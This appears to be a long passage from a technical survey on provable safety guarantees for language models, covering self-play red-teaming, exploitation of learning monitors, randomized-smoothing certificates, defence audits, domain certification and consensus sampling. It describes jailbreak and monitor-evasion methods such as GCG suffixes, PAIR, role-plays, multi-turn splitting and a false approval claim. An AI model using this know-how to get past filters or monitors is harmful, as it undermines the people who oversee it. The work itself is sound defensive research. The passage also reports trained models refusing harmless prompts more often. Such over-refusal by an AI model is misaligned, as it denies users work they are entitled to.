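Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. They alternate between training the defender and the attacker, and stop after 200 steps. Getting close to equilibrium would still be valuable. If no attacker could lower the defender's reward by more than 0.01, and the defender could gain no more than 0.01 by refusing everything, the defender's average reward would be at least −0.02 on every prompt. For prompts where safe replies score 0, this limits unsafe replies to 2%. But to show that no attacker could lower the reward further, someone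 would have to rule out every untried prompt, which is the problem the theorem seemed to solve.

Training may also fail to settle. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example in which two players who respond to each other's last move repeat the same cycle forever. The same happens with the two filters. The attacker answers filter A with role-play, the developer switches to filter B, the attacker switches to code, and the developer goes back to filter A. Over time the developer uses each filter half the time, which is the optimal mix, but whichever filter is in place when training stops guarantees at most 30%. Deng and colleagues note that when both sides of a zero-sum game use no-regret algorithms, their strategies averaged over time converge to an equilibrium. However, developers normally release the final model rather than a random mixture of all its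 earlier versions.

Many training methods also penalise the defender for moving away from the original model. With a standard penalty of this kind, even the optimal defender keeps some chance of giving any reply the original model could give. If the penalty has weight 0.1 and an unsafe reply scores 1 less than a safe one, training divides the odds of the unsafe reply by e^10, or about 22,000, but an attacker who can try many times may still get one.

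The proof also assumes that the attacker can switch to any prompt that works. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker is a model with at most 14 billion parameters that rewrites requests from a fixed data set and is rewarded for preserving their intent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only attackers who satisfy the training constraints. Nearly 100% of the defender's replies were harmless during training against this attacker, but adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, later drew harmful replies from the five trained models 21% to 54% of the time.

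Researchers have tried to strengthen the attacker that the defender trains against. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker in advance so that the defender doesn't dominate. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against a diverse collection of defenders, which makes its attacks more varied. Both changes make the training attacker a better stand-in for real ones, but neither lets it reach every possible prompt.

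Even at an exact equilibrium, safety is defined by the judge model's ratings, so the defender may give a dangerous answer that the judge misclassifies as harmless. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared two types of judge. Their method, AdvGame, normally uses a judge that picks the better of two replies. When they used one that scores each reply separately, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the trained defender rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. They think this is because models can exploit errors in individual scores more easily.

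Three research groups tested Self-RedTeam's version of the Qwen2.5-7B model on adversarial prompts from the WildGuardTest benchmark, each with a different judge. Liu and colleagues used the judge from training and found a failure rate of 17.9%, while Wen and colleagues found 25.5% and Paulus and colleagues found 22.0%. All three found large improvements over the original model, so the training did more than teach the defender to fool one judge. But a certifier who reported only the 17.9% would understate the failure rate by the other two judges' standards.

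The last premise is that a safe refusal is always available, which is usually reasonable for a model that only writes text. It also fits the rewards Wen and colleagues used, where every safe reply scores at least 0.5 and every unsafe reply scores at most −0.5.

Self-RedTeam fits it less well. Its training penalises refusals of harmless requests to prevent the defender from refusing everything. Liu and colleagues interpret this penalty as a constraint that permits only defenders that don't refuse harmless requests, and state that the theorem still applies. But their proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the constraint rules out. A proof could instead use a defender that refuses only harmful requests, but this would require every prompt's text to show whether it is harmful, and a student and an attacker can send the same chemistry question.

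### What self-play has achieved

Paulus and colleagues argue that safety training shouldn't be a zero-sum game. If the attacker's only aim is to lower the defender's score, it can win by getting the defender to write gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker is a separate model from the defender, and it instead tries to make the defender answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones.

Paulus and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks on defenders based on Qwen2.5-7B. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the defender's replies. TAP does the same but explores several branches of rewrites. GCG uses the defender's parameters to search for a string of characters that makes the defender comply. The table gives the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test set for which each attack succeeded.

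| Safety training | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

AdvGame did much better against readable prompts, the kind its attacker learned to write, than against GCG's character strings. Liu and colleagues had reported a larger effect for Self-RedTeam in their own PAIR test, a drop from 30.5% to 18.5%, so the measured effect can depend considerably on the details of the attack and its judge.

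Training against an attacker that adapts seems to help. Paulus and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that learned only to format its prompts correctly. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against this defender 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the defender trained against an adapting attacker. In a similar comparison by Liu and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model failed on 50.5% of WildJailbreak attacks after training on fixed prompts and on 37.2% after self-play. Their attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks when the defender was fixed, but no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. This greater variety probably explains some of the benefit.

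The measured improvement from MAGIC's defender training depends heavily on the test. Wen and colleagues first taught the attacker 20 ways of rewriting prompts, then alternated between training the attacker and the defender. For Qwen2.5-7B, the failure rate on adversarial prompts from WildGuardTest fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. Against X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans whole conversations, the rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%, where a harmful request counted as a failure if any of ten strategies worked.

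A defender at the equilibrium described by the theorem would have a failure rate of zero in both tests, if the judges were right. These results support self-play as a training method, but they show that none of the trained models was close to an equilibrium with an unrestricted attacker. A certifier should test a model trained by self-play like any other, without assuming that the theorem's guarantee holds for it.

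Some of the improvement may also come from the models refusing more often. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts that look harmful, AdvGame reduced Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 98.8% to 69.9%. The drop was much smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, which still complied with 94.4% of them.

### Defenders that keep learning

A developer who keeps adjusting the defence after release can use a no-regret algorithm, but an attacker who plans ahead may exploit how the algorithm learns. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to its own Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The opponent only has to play the same mixed strategy until the learner settles on the best response.

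In the review example, this puts the attacker in the leader's position. If attacks make up just under 10% of requests, the developer loses slightly less with light review than with strict review, so the algorithm learns to use light review. The developer then loses nearly 1 per request, compared with 0.2 under the public commitment. A developer who knows what deters attackers can therefore do better by committing to a policy than by continually adapting.

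Deng and colleagues prove that a defender who learns with low external regret limits an attacker to its Stackelberg value in the long run if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount, or if the defender has only two options. In other games, a defender with three options can be much easier to exploit. Their example is an artificial game in which the attacker chooses a row and the defender a column, written here with the attacker's payoff first.

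| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker's Stackelberg value is 0. The attacker gains only when it plays Bottom and the defender plays Right, but if the attacker commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the defender's best response is Middle.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the defender always picks the column that would have earned the most so far. The attacker plays Top for the first 500 rounds, which brings the defender's totals to 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so the defender plays Left. The attacker then switches to Bottom. After 50 more rounds, the total for Left has fallen to 0 and the defender moves to Right. Middle would be a better response, but its total is still −450 and doesn't reach 0 until the game ends. The attacker earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds,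 or 900 in all.

The defender has no external regret, because its total is 0 and no single column would have earned more. But playing Middle every time it played Right would have earned another 450, so its swap regret is 450. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 have the same weakness, since they also favour whichever option has the best total so far.

Low swap regret prevents this kind of exploitation. Deng and colleagues prove this by grouping the rounds according to the defender's choice. Within each group, the attacker's moves average to a mixed strategy. If swap regret is low, the defender's choice must be close to a best response to that strategy, because otherwise the defender would have done better by replacing the choice throughout the group. An attacker whose opponent plays a best response earns at most the Stackelberg value, so this limit holds approximately over the whole game, even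 if the attacker adapts to everything that has happened so far.

The limit may take a long time to become useful. Hartline describes a game in which a small mistake by the learner greatly benefits the opponent. Suppose each mistake lowers the defender's payoff by 0.01 and raises the attacker's by 1, and the attacker's Stackelberg value is 0. A swap regret of 0.005 per round then lets the attacker gain 0.5 per round. The swap-regret bound for 20 filters and 100,000 attacks was 7,740, or 0.077 per attack, which would not restrict this attacker at all.

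*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that low swap regret is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every game of this type. If an algorithm has swap regret *R* on some sequence of payoffs, one can construct a game in which an opponent earns *R*/2 more than its Stackelberg value. The constructed game may look nothing like the one a particular developer faces, so an algorithm with high swap regret could still be adequate for the developer's game, but showing this would require a separate argument.

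Stronger conditions are necessary when the defender has private information that affects its choices, such as what other users are currently sending. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game. Mansour and colleagues give an example in which the defender runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each situation, and an attacker can still beat the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round. They prove that a stronger condition, low polytope swap regret, is sufficient. Polytope swap regret measures how much the defender would have gained by replacing some complete plans with others, where a complete plan specifies a response to every situation. Their algorithm for keeping this regret low takes time that grows with the number of plans, which is about 10 trillion for 20 filters and ten situations.

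Hartline notes that low swap regret is also not enough in games with several moves per round. A conversation in which an attacker builds up to a harmful request over many turns is such a game, so a developer can't rule out exploitation by showing that the monitor has low swap regret on individual replies.

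## Certificates for every small change to a prompt

A model trained against an attacker may still be vulnerable to prompts that weren't tried in training. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote among the outputs. It can prove a claim about an enormous number of untried prompts, as long as each is close to one that the certifier has tested.

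For example, suppose a monitor never reads the whole of a 100-token prompt. It judges random selections of 20 tokens, and blocks the prompt if it flags more than half of them. An attacker then replaces three tokens of a harmful prompt. The chance that a selection contains none of the three is

$$\frac{80}{100}\times\frac{79}{99}\times\frac{78}{98}\approx 50.8\%.$$

The monitor gives those selections the same verdict as before, so the attack can lower the share of flagged selections by at most 49.2 percentage points. If the monitor flagged 99.5% of selections before the attack, it still flags at least 50.3% and therefore blocks the prompt, no matter which tokens the attacker replaced or what they were replaced with. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the monitor except which tokens it will select.

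If four tokens are replaced, only 40% of selections contain none of them, and the guarantee no longer holds. Selections of 10 tokens would extend the guarantee to six replacements, but the monitor would then have to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), which certifies a jailbreak classifier by deleting tokens at random, describes the same trade-off.

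### The SmoothLLM formula

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies random alteration and voting to the language model itself. The defence makes *N* copies of a prompt, randomly replaces a fraction *q* of the characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A judge decides which answers are jailbroken. If more than half are, the defence returns one of the jailbroken answers. Otherwise, it returns one of the others.

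The formula for how often this works concerns prompts that consist of a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix, such as the character strings that GCG finds. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k*-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least *k* of its characters change. Let the prompt have *m* characters, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, and let *M* be *qm* rounded down. The derivation has three steps:

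1. The defence picks *M* positions at random. Let $H_i$ be the chance that exactly *i* of them are in the suffix, which is $\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}/\binom{m}{M}$.
2. Each new character comes from an alphabet of *v* characters, so it differs from the old one with probability (*v* − 1)/*v*. Let $B_i$ be the chance that at least *k* of the *i* characters really change. The chance that one copy fails to jailbreak the model is then
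$$\alpha=\sum_{i\ge k}H_i\,B_i.$$
3. The defence holds if at least half of the *N* independent copies fail, so its probability is 1 minus the chance that fewer than half do:
$$\Pr[\text{defence holds}]=1-\sum_{j<N/2}\binom{N}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j}.$$

(Robey and colleagues print $\binom{M}{i}$ in place of $\binom{m_S}{i}$, which is a slip.)

This example uses their average lengths for attacks on Llama 2, a prompt of 168 characters including a suffix of 95, and an alphabet of 100 characters. With *q* = 5%, the defence replaces eight characters per copy. We assume the jailbreak fails once four suffix characters change. At least four of the eight positions are in the suffix 77.4% of the time, but a character is occasionally replaced by itself, which lowers α to 76.3%. With ten copies, the defence then holds 98.5% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *k*.

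| Changes needed to break the jailbreak (*k*) | Chance that one copy fails | Chance that the defence holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.5% | 99.997% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 62% |
| 6 | 23.2% | 6% |

### Coin flips and assumptions

The 98.5% probability comes from the defender's random choices. An attacker who can't see those choices in advance can't influence them, and can only get new ones by sending the same prompt again. If the attacker sent it 50 times, at least one submission would get through about half the time.

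The value of *k*, however, depends on the jailbreak, which the attacker chooses. Replacing a jailbreak that fails after four changes with one that fails only after six raises the attacker's chance of success from 1.5% to 94%. Extra copies would make this worse, because voting makes the more common outcome even more likely. If *k* is larger than *M*, every copy stays jailbroken and the formula gives a defence probability of zero.

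The formula therefore gives a bound for every attacker whose suffix is *k*-unstable, but nobody has shown that attackers are limited to such suffixes. Robey and colleagues inferred the assumption from tests of GCG, whose success rate on the Vicuna model fell from 98% to below 1% under their defence. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites prompts in readable language, fell by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also optimised a version of GCG against a simplified stand-in for the defence and found it no stronger than the original, but these GCG results are evidence about one attack method and don't put a limit on *k*.

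### Two weaker assumptions

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the success of GCG suffixes doesn't drop to zero at any particular number of changes. It falls off gradually and levels out slightly above zero. They therefore call a suffix (*k*, ε)-unstable if, once the random alteration has changed at least *k* of its characters, the jailbreak still works with probability at most ε. If *X* is the number of altered positions in the suffix, each copy fails with probability

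$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\Pr[X\ge k].$$

The voting formula stays the same. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the altered copies.

To apply the guarantee, they fitted a curve to the success of GCG suffixes on Llama 2 after *k* changes, $0.292e^{-0.376k}+0.013$. In their worked example, they set the acceptable risk ε to 5% and used the curve to find the smallest *k* that meets it, which is 6, where the curve gives 4.4%. But the guarantee needs an ε that holds for the suffix in use, and the curve is an average over many suffixes. By the same curve, only about 30% of suffixes work unchanged, and the attacker will discard the rest. Among those that work, the average survival rate after six changes is about 14%, and a few could survive nearly every time. In their example of a 240-character prompt with ten copies, the guarantee exceeds 99.9% at ε = 5% but falls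 to about 60% for a suffix with ε = 50%.

In May 2026, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, added a second stage. After damaging each copy at random, their defence repairs it, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, so that the model receives normal text. Their theorem states that the defence holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the model refuses each processed copy with probability

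$$\alpha(q)\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For ten copies and δ = 5%, that is 88.7%. (Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but by the exact voting formula about 70% is enough.) The theorem thus assumes that the model already refuses most processed copies of the attacker's prompt, and voting then makes refusal more reliable. To connect this to the amount of damage, they also assume that α(*q*) is at least α(0) + *Lq* for some *L* > 0. They call *L* a Lipschitz constant, which normally limits how fast a quantity can change. Here *L* has to guarantee a minimum rate of increase, and an attacker can look for prompts for which α doesn't increase.

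Their tests are more informative than the theorem. When PAIR attacked the defended system directly, the better version of the defence let through 22% of attacks on Vicuna (compared with 60% for SmoothLLM), 12% on Qwen2.5 (28%), 16% on GPT-3.5 (40%) and 2% on Llama 2 (8%). The repair stage helps considerably, but a certifier couldn't have derived any of these figures from the guarantee.

### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

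Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy audited six defences in *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), using jailbreaks that have no fragile suffix. They collected 100 fluent prompts from public sources, mostly role-plays, hypothetical scenarios and rephrased requests, whose effect comes from their meaning. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and predicted what the data would look like if that assumption failed. They ran the defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, producing 13,800 records. A classifier judged the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

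Four of the models refused all 100 prompts even without a defence. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded under each of the five defences for single prompts, on average and for the two weaker models.

| Defence | Six-model average | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-Check: deletes the end of the prompt and filters what remains | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
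| Self-Denoised Smoothing: hides words and has the model fill them in | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic Smoothing: votes over paraphrases | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter: looks for improbable text | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

Erase-and-Check's theorem covers attacks that add a suffix no longer than the maximum deletion. One of the shortened versions is then the original harmful request, and the filter can catch it. These prompts had no suffix to remove, so deleting 10%, 30% or 50% of the text gave the same average success rate.

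Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make models less safe, mainly because the success rate of attacks on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. This is weak evidence, because it was the largest increase among 30 comparisons and its p-value was about 0.03 before correcting for multiple comparisons. Erase-and-Check can only block prompts, so it shouldn't help attacks succeed, yet their success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% under it. Some of these differences are therefore probably noise from sampling or judging. The finding that SmoothLLM gave no consistent protection is better supported. The formula also predicts it, since altering a few characters doesn't change what a role-play means.

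The sixth defence monitors conversations and adds up evidence of harm from turn to turn. When the researchers split harmful goals across four turns, 42% of conversations ended in a jailbreak. The monitor flagged 12% of those and 15% of the conversations that ended safely. Its rule is the fastest possible detector under certain conditions. One is that suspicion scores rise once an attack begins, but each of the four turns looked innocent.

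The attackers in this audit didn't know which defence was running and didn't adapt to it. An adaptive attacker could do at least as well by sending the same prompts.

### Changing text and image together

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a safety filter that reads a text and an image together. Like the proof in the token-selection example, its proof assumes nothing about how fragile an attack is. Some pairs are harmful even though each half is harmless alone, as with many hateful memes. Separate certificates for the text and the image don't certify the pair, because each holds only if the attacker leaves the other half unchanged.

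For an image, the defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Suppose the filter flags a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. If an attacker changes the image by a distance of at most *r* (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), the flagged share stays at or above

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p_A$ = 90% and *r* = σ, at least 61% of copies remain flagged. The bound comes from imagining the worst filter consistent with $p_A$. That filter flags the noisy images whose likelihood the attack reduces by the largest factor, then the next most affected, and so on until the flagged share reaches $p_A$. The text noise replaces tokens at random. For the pair, Delattre and colleagues multiply the two changes in likelihood and find the worst filter for the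 product.

They tested this on memes that their filter, LLaVA-Guard, rated unsafe only when the image and text were combined. In the 100 cases where at least one method could certify something, the certificate covered about three added tokens on average. Almost none covered five or more, even with the image unchanged. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text rather than only add them at the end, the average was a third of a token. Each certificate took 10,000 runs of the filter, or about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor.

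Even a certificate for three tokens required a very low blocking threshold. The defence blocks an input if the filter flags more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, so one flag among 10,000 copies is enough. This makes it hard for attackers to get through, but a harmless input also passes only if the filter flags none of its copies.

Delattre and colleagues also attacked the certified quantity itself, which is the share of noisy copies that the filter rates safe. Their attack used the noise distribution and adjusted both text and image to raise that share. Within the certified limits, it reached about 74%, far below the 99.995% needed to get past the threshold. With four more tokens than the certificate allowed, it reached 90%, which was still not enough. The test found no sign of an error in the proof or the code, but it used only 20 examples, and an attack that fails even outside the certified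 region can't show how tight the bound is.

### Does certified robustness imply security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certification doesn't yet make a model secure. A certificate measures how far an input is from the nearest one that would get a different verdict, not whether the current verdict is right. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with a 75% vote. It would certify every input, including those it gets wrong. An input that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated this with changes large enough that the altered image received a wrong label and a "spoofed" certificate.

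They also argue that certificates can help attackers, based on an experiment by Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*. An attacker who wants the smallest change that fools an image classifier can use certificates in two ways:

1. While the label is still correct, the certificate guarantees that no success lies within its radius. The attacker skips that region and takes a longer step.
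2. Once the label is wrong, the new certificate guarantees that everything within its radius is also misclassified. The attacker can move almost that far back towards the original image without checking.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the median size of a successful change was 0.83 with this method, compared with 0.92 for the best ordinary attack, and the search took a quarter of the time. The method also found smaller changes on the larger images of ImageNet, but it succeeded on 63% of images, compared with 82% for the ordinary attack. The researchers recommend keeping certificates and class scores confidential.

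The best reply is that none of these attacks broke a certificate, as the 2023 paper emphasises. Every successful change was outside the certified radius, where the guarantee does not apply. Secrecy is also a poor remedy, since anyone who knows the class scores and the noise level can recompute the certificate, and a guarantee that depends on hiding the radius violates Kerckhoffs's principle. The leak matters even less for jailbreaks, because a person who writes one has no original to stay close to, unlike an attacker on images, who wants changes too small to notice.

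The first objection is harder to answer, but certifiers can work around it by choosing the inputs themselves. Delattre and colleagues start from requests known to be harmful and certify only the verdict "unsafe", so they know the certified verdict is correct. The certificate then guarantees that no small change to those requests will flip the verdict. It gives no assurance about an unfamiliar prompt that the filter classifies as safe.

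### Which attackers a bound on edit distance covers

Within its limits, such a certificate covers far more changes than any red team could test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion ways to add three tokens to a request, and 10,000 runs of a filter can rule out all of them as attacks. Searching among them doesn't help an attacker, even one who knows the filter, the noise and the certificate.

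The certificate is useful when something outside the model enforces the limit, for example when an attacker controls only a short field in a form that an AI agent reads. It also covers typing errors and people who make tiny edits to a known harmful request. But it applies only to the kind of edit assumed in the proof. A bound on replaced characters doesn't cover inserted ones, because adding one letter at the front of a prompt shifts all the others and can change the character at nearly every position.

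Most attackers aren't limited to small changes. The GCG suffixes that motivated SmoothLLM averaged 95 characters, and the false claim of approval that defeated most of Ray's monitors was 16 tokens long, about five times the average budget that Delattre and colleagues could certify. Someone who translates a request, turns it into a story or spreads it over several turns changes nearly every token. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, places attacks on a model's safety behaviour largely outside the scope of current certificates. A guarantee against these attackers can't depend on how close their prompts are to known ones, but it might limit what the system can output.

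## Guarantees from limiting what the system may say or do

Nobody can list every prompt an attacker might write, but an assistant built for a narrow task has a limited range of proper answers, and an AI agent acts only through the tools its developer provides. A limit on those answers or actions holds for every prompt if the prompt can't change the limit.

### A small model that caps a large one

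Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider assistants that should stay on one subject, such as medicine. They combine a capable general model *L* with a small "guide" model *G*, which they train from scratch on medical text only. The guide never sees the user's prompt. Their algorithm, VALID, answers a prompt *x* as follows:

1. The large model writes a response *y* of *N* tokens.
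2. The system calculates *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability that the large model would write this response to this prompt, and *G*(*y*), the probability that the guide would write it at all.
3. If $L(y|x)\le c^N G(y)$, where the developer chooses *c*, the system returns the response.
4. Otherwise the large model tries again. After *T* rejected responses, the system refuses.

Suppose the large model gives each token of a response a probability of 0.1. The guide might give each token 0.05 if the response is medical and 0.01 if it is off-topic. With *c* = 4, the system accepts the medical response, because the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of only 2 per token, and rejects the off-topic one, where the factor is 10.

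The guarantee follows directly. In each round, the large model writes *y* with probability *L*(*y*|*x*), and the system returns *y* only if that probability is at most $c^N G(y)$. There are at most *T* rounds, so the probability *M*(*y*|*x*) that the system returns *y* satisfies

$$M(y|x)\le T\,c^N\,G(y)\quad\text{for every prompt } x.$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no jailbreak, known or future, can raise the limit. For the off-topic response above, with 20 tokens and *T* = 1, the limit is 0.04^20, or about 10^−28. If a prompt makes the large model likely to write that response, the system rejects the response.

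In the medical test, the large model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. Answers to questions on other subjects, such as geography, served as forbidden responses. Capping the probability of each forbidden response at 10^−5 meant rejecting 15% of proper medical answers. The score on PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with this cap and to 47.7% with a cap of 10^−10. A question counted toward the score only if the model chose the right option and the filter accepted the full reference answer.

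### One response or all of them

The cap applies to each response separately, but an attacker rarely cares about the exact wording. Suppose a prompt makes the large model choose each of 20 tokens from 25 equally likely alternatives, and every combination is a forbidden answer. Each answer has a probability of 0.04^20, and the system accepts it if the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01. The probabilities of all 25^20 answers add up to 1, so the system gives a forbidden answer every time without exceeding the cap on any of them. Real text has far fewer interchangeable words, but an attacker could still try to make the model vary its wording.

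The limits for all forbidden responses of *N* tokens add up to $T c^N$ times the guide's own probability of writing one of them. With *c* = 4, $c^N$ is about 10^12 for 20 tokens and 10^120 for 200. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is impractical to calculate and instead certify the worst single response in a test set. They suggest a cap of about 10^−9 for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. That cap is about right for one particular response, but it may have to be a million times lower if a million forbidden responses are possible.

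The method suits narrow assistants because the guide has to assign forbidden text a low probability. A guide trained on tax advice will assign a very low probability to bomb-making instructions. The guide for a general assistant would have to learn chemistry, and might then assign dangerous instructions about the same probability as harmless ones. Even a medical assistant could still recommend a dangerous dose, since the guide probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The guide also assesses an answer without taking the question into account, so a system that correctly answers "Once a year" to a question about tax returns might give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower.

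### Agreement among several models

Consensus sampling works without a list of permitted subjects or a definition of harm. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that a developer has *k* models and believes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. For each prompt, the system does the following:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write a response.
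2. Calculate how likely each of the *k* models was to write that response.
3. Return the response with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If step 3 returns nothing, start again. After *R* rounds without a result, abstain.

In this example with three models and *s* = 2, the third model is unsafe.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of acceptance |
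|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Safe answer B | 39.9% | 59.9% | 10% | 68% |
| Dangerous answer | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.33% |

For the dangerous answer, the two lowest likelihoods average 0.1% and all three average about 30%, so the system accepts it 0.33% of the time. With five rounds, the system returns the dangerous answer 0.2% of the time and abstains 5% of the time. A system that picked a model at random would return the dangerous answer 30% of the time.

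To see why this works in general, multiply the chance of drawing a response, which is its average likelihood over all *k* models, by its chance of acceptance. The result is the average of its *s* lowest likelihoods, which can't exceed its average over the *s* safe models. It follows that over *R* rounds

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe response}]\;\le\;R\times(\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}).$$

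In the example, the bound is 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%. It holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", however the other models behave.

Against jailbreaks, the bound depends on how the safest models respond to the same prompt. If a jailbreak makes every model comply half the time, the bound exceeds 100% after two rounds. Kalai and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks work on many models, and expect the method to be more useful against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a particular model.

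The system may abstain when the safe models tend to word an answer differently. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all responses, of the lower of their two likelihoods. For models 1 and 2, it is 40% + 39.9% + 0.1% = 80%. With three models and *s* = 2, the chance of abstaining is at most $(1-\text{overlap}/2)^R$, which is 7.8% here.

Safe models usually overlap much less on long answers. Suppose an answer has 500 independent choices between two equally good wordings. One safe model picks the first wording 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. They overlap by 80% on each choice, but by less than 0.004% on the whole answer. If the third model gives all these answers zero probability, the system needs over 50,000 rounds on average to return one, and the risk bound grows with every round. Consensus sampling is therefore more practical for short, tightly specified outputs,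 such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

### A repair that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) argued that consensus sampling abstains too often and that colluding unsafe models can easily manipulate it. The paper proposed a version that always returns a response. If all *R* rounds fail, the system takes the *s* rejected responses that came closest to acceptance, adds up the *k* − *s* highest likelihoods for each, and returns the response with the largest total.

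The complaint about abstention is fair, but the fix weakens the protection because unsafe models can easily inflate the highest likelihoods. In the example with three models, if only one of the five rejected responses is safe, the final step compares it with the dangerous answer. It selects the dangerous answer, whose highest likelihood is 90%, against at most 60% for the safe response. This raises the dangerous answer's overall probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%.

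Kalai and colleagues also prove that any method that never abstains must take more risk as the models agree less. Let *Z* be the probability that one round of consensus sampling returns a response. Any method that never abstains returns some response at least 1/*Z* times as often as some group of *s* models does on average. In the example, 1/*Z* is about 2.2, but for the long answers with 500 choices it is over 50,000.

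The safety proof for the repair assumes that the chance of *R* failed rounds is negligible. In the paper's simulations, though, ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 72% of runs when unsafe models were in the minority. The repair raised the "safe rate", the share of runs that end with a response from a safe model, from 20% to 83%, but this measure counts abstentions as failures. After subtracting abstentions, unsafe models supplied the response in 8% of runs before the repair and 17% after it. When the unsafe models colluded, the figures were 16% and 32%. A response from an unsafe model isn't always harmful, but the original method is the better choice for a developer who prefers a refusal to a dangerous answer.

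### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that labels requests as harmful or harmless can also abstain, for instance by passing a request to a human reviewer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee for this kind of monitor against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They train a classifier on *n* labelled examples and draw *n* test examples from the same distribution. The attacker, who knows the training data, the classifier and the correct labels, can replace any number of the test examples with inputs of their choice. The monitor then uses the whole unlabelled test batch to decide which examples to abstain on.

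The Rejectron algorithm searches for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test batch. It rejects the test examples they disagree on, then repeats the search on the rest until it finds no such classifier.

The proof assumes that the correct labelling rule is itself one of the available classifiers. If the first classifier mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the batch on examples that the monitor still accepts, the correct rule would be a suitable second classifier, so the search would not have ended. The algorithm also never rejects a training example. The original test examples come from the same distribution, so it probably rejects few of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, mistakes and rejections of original examples each make up at most

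$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

of the batch, where *d* is the VC dimension, the earlier measure of how complex a family of rules is.

The monitor has to see the batch first because an attacker who finds one mislabelled example can send it thousands of times. The cluster of copies is suspicious even if each one looks ordinary.

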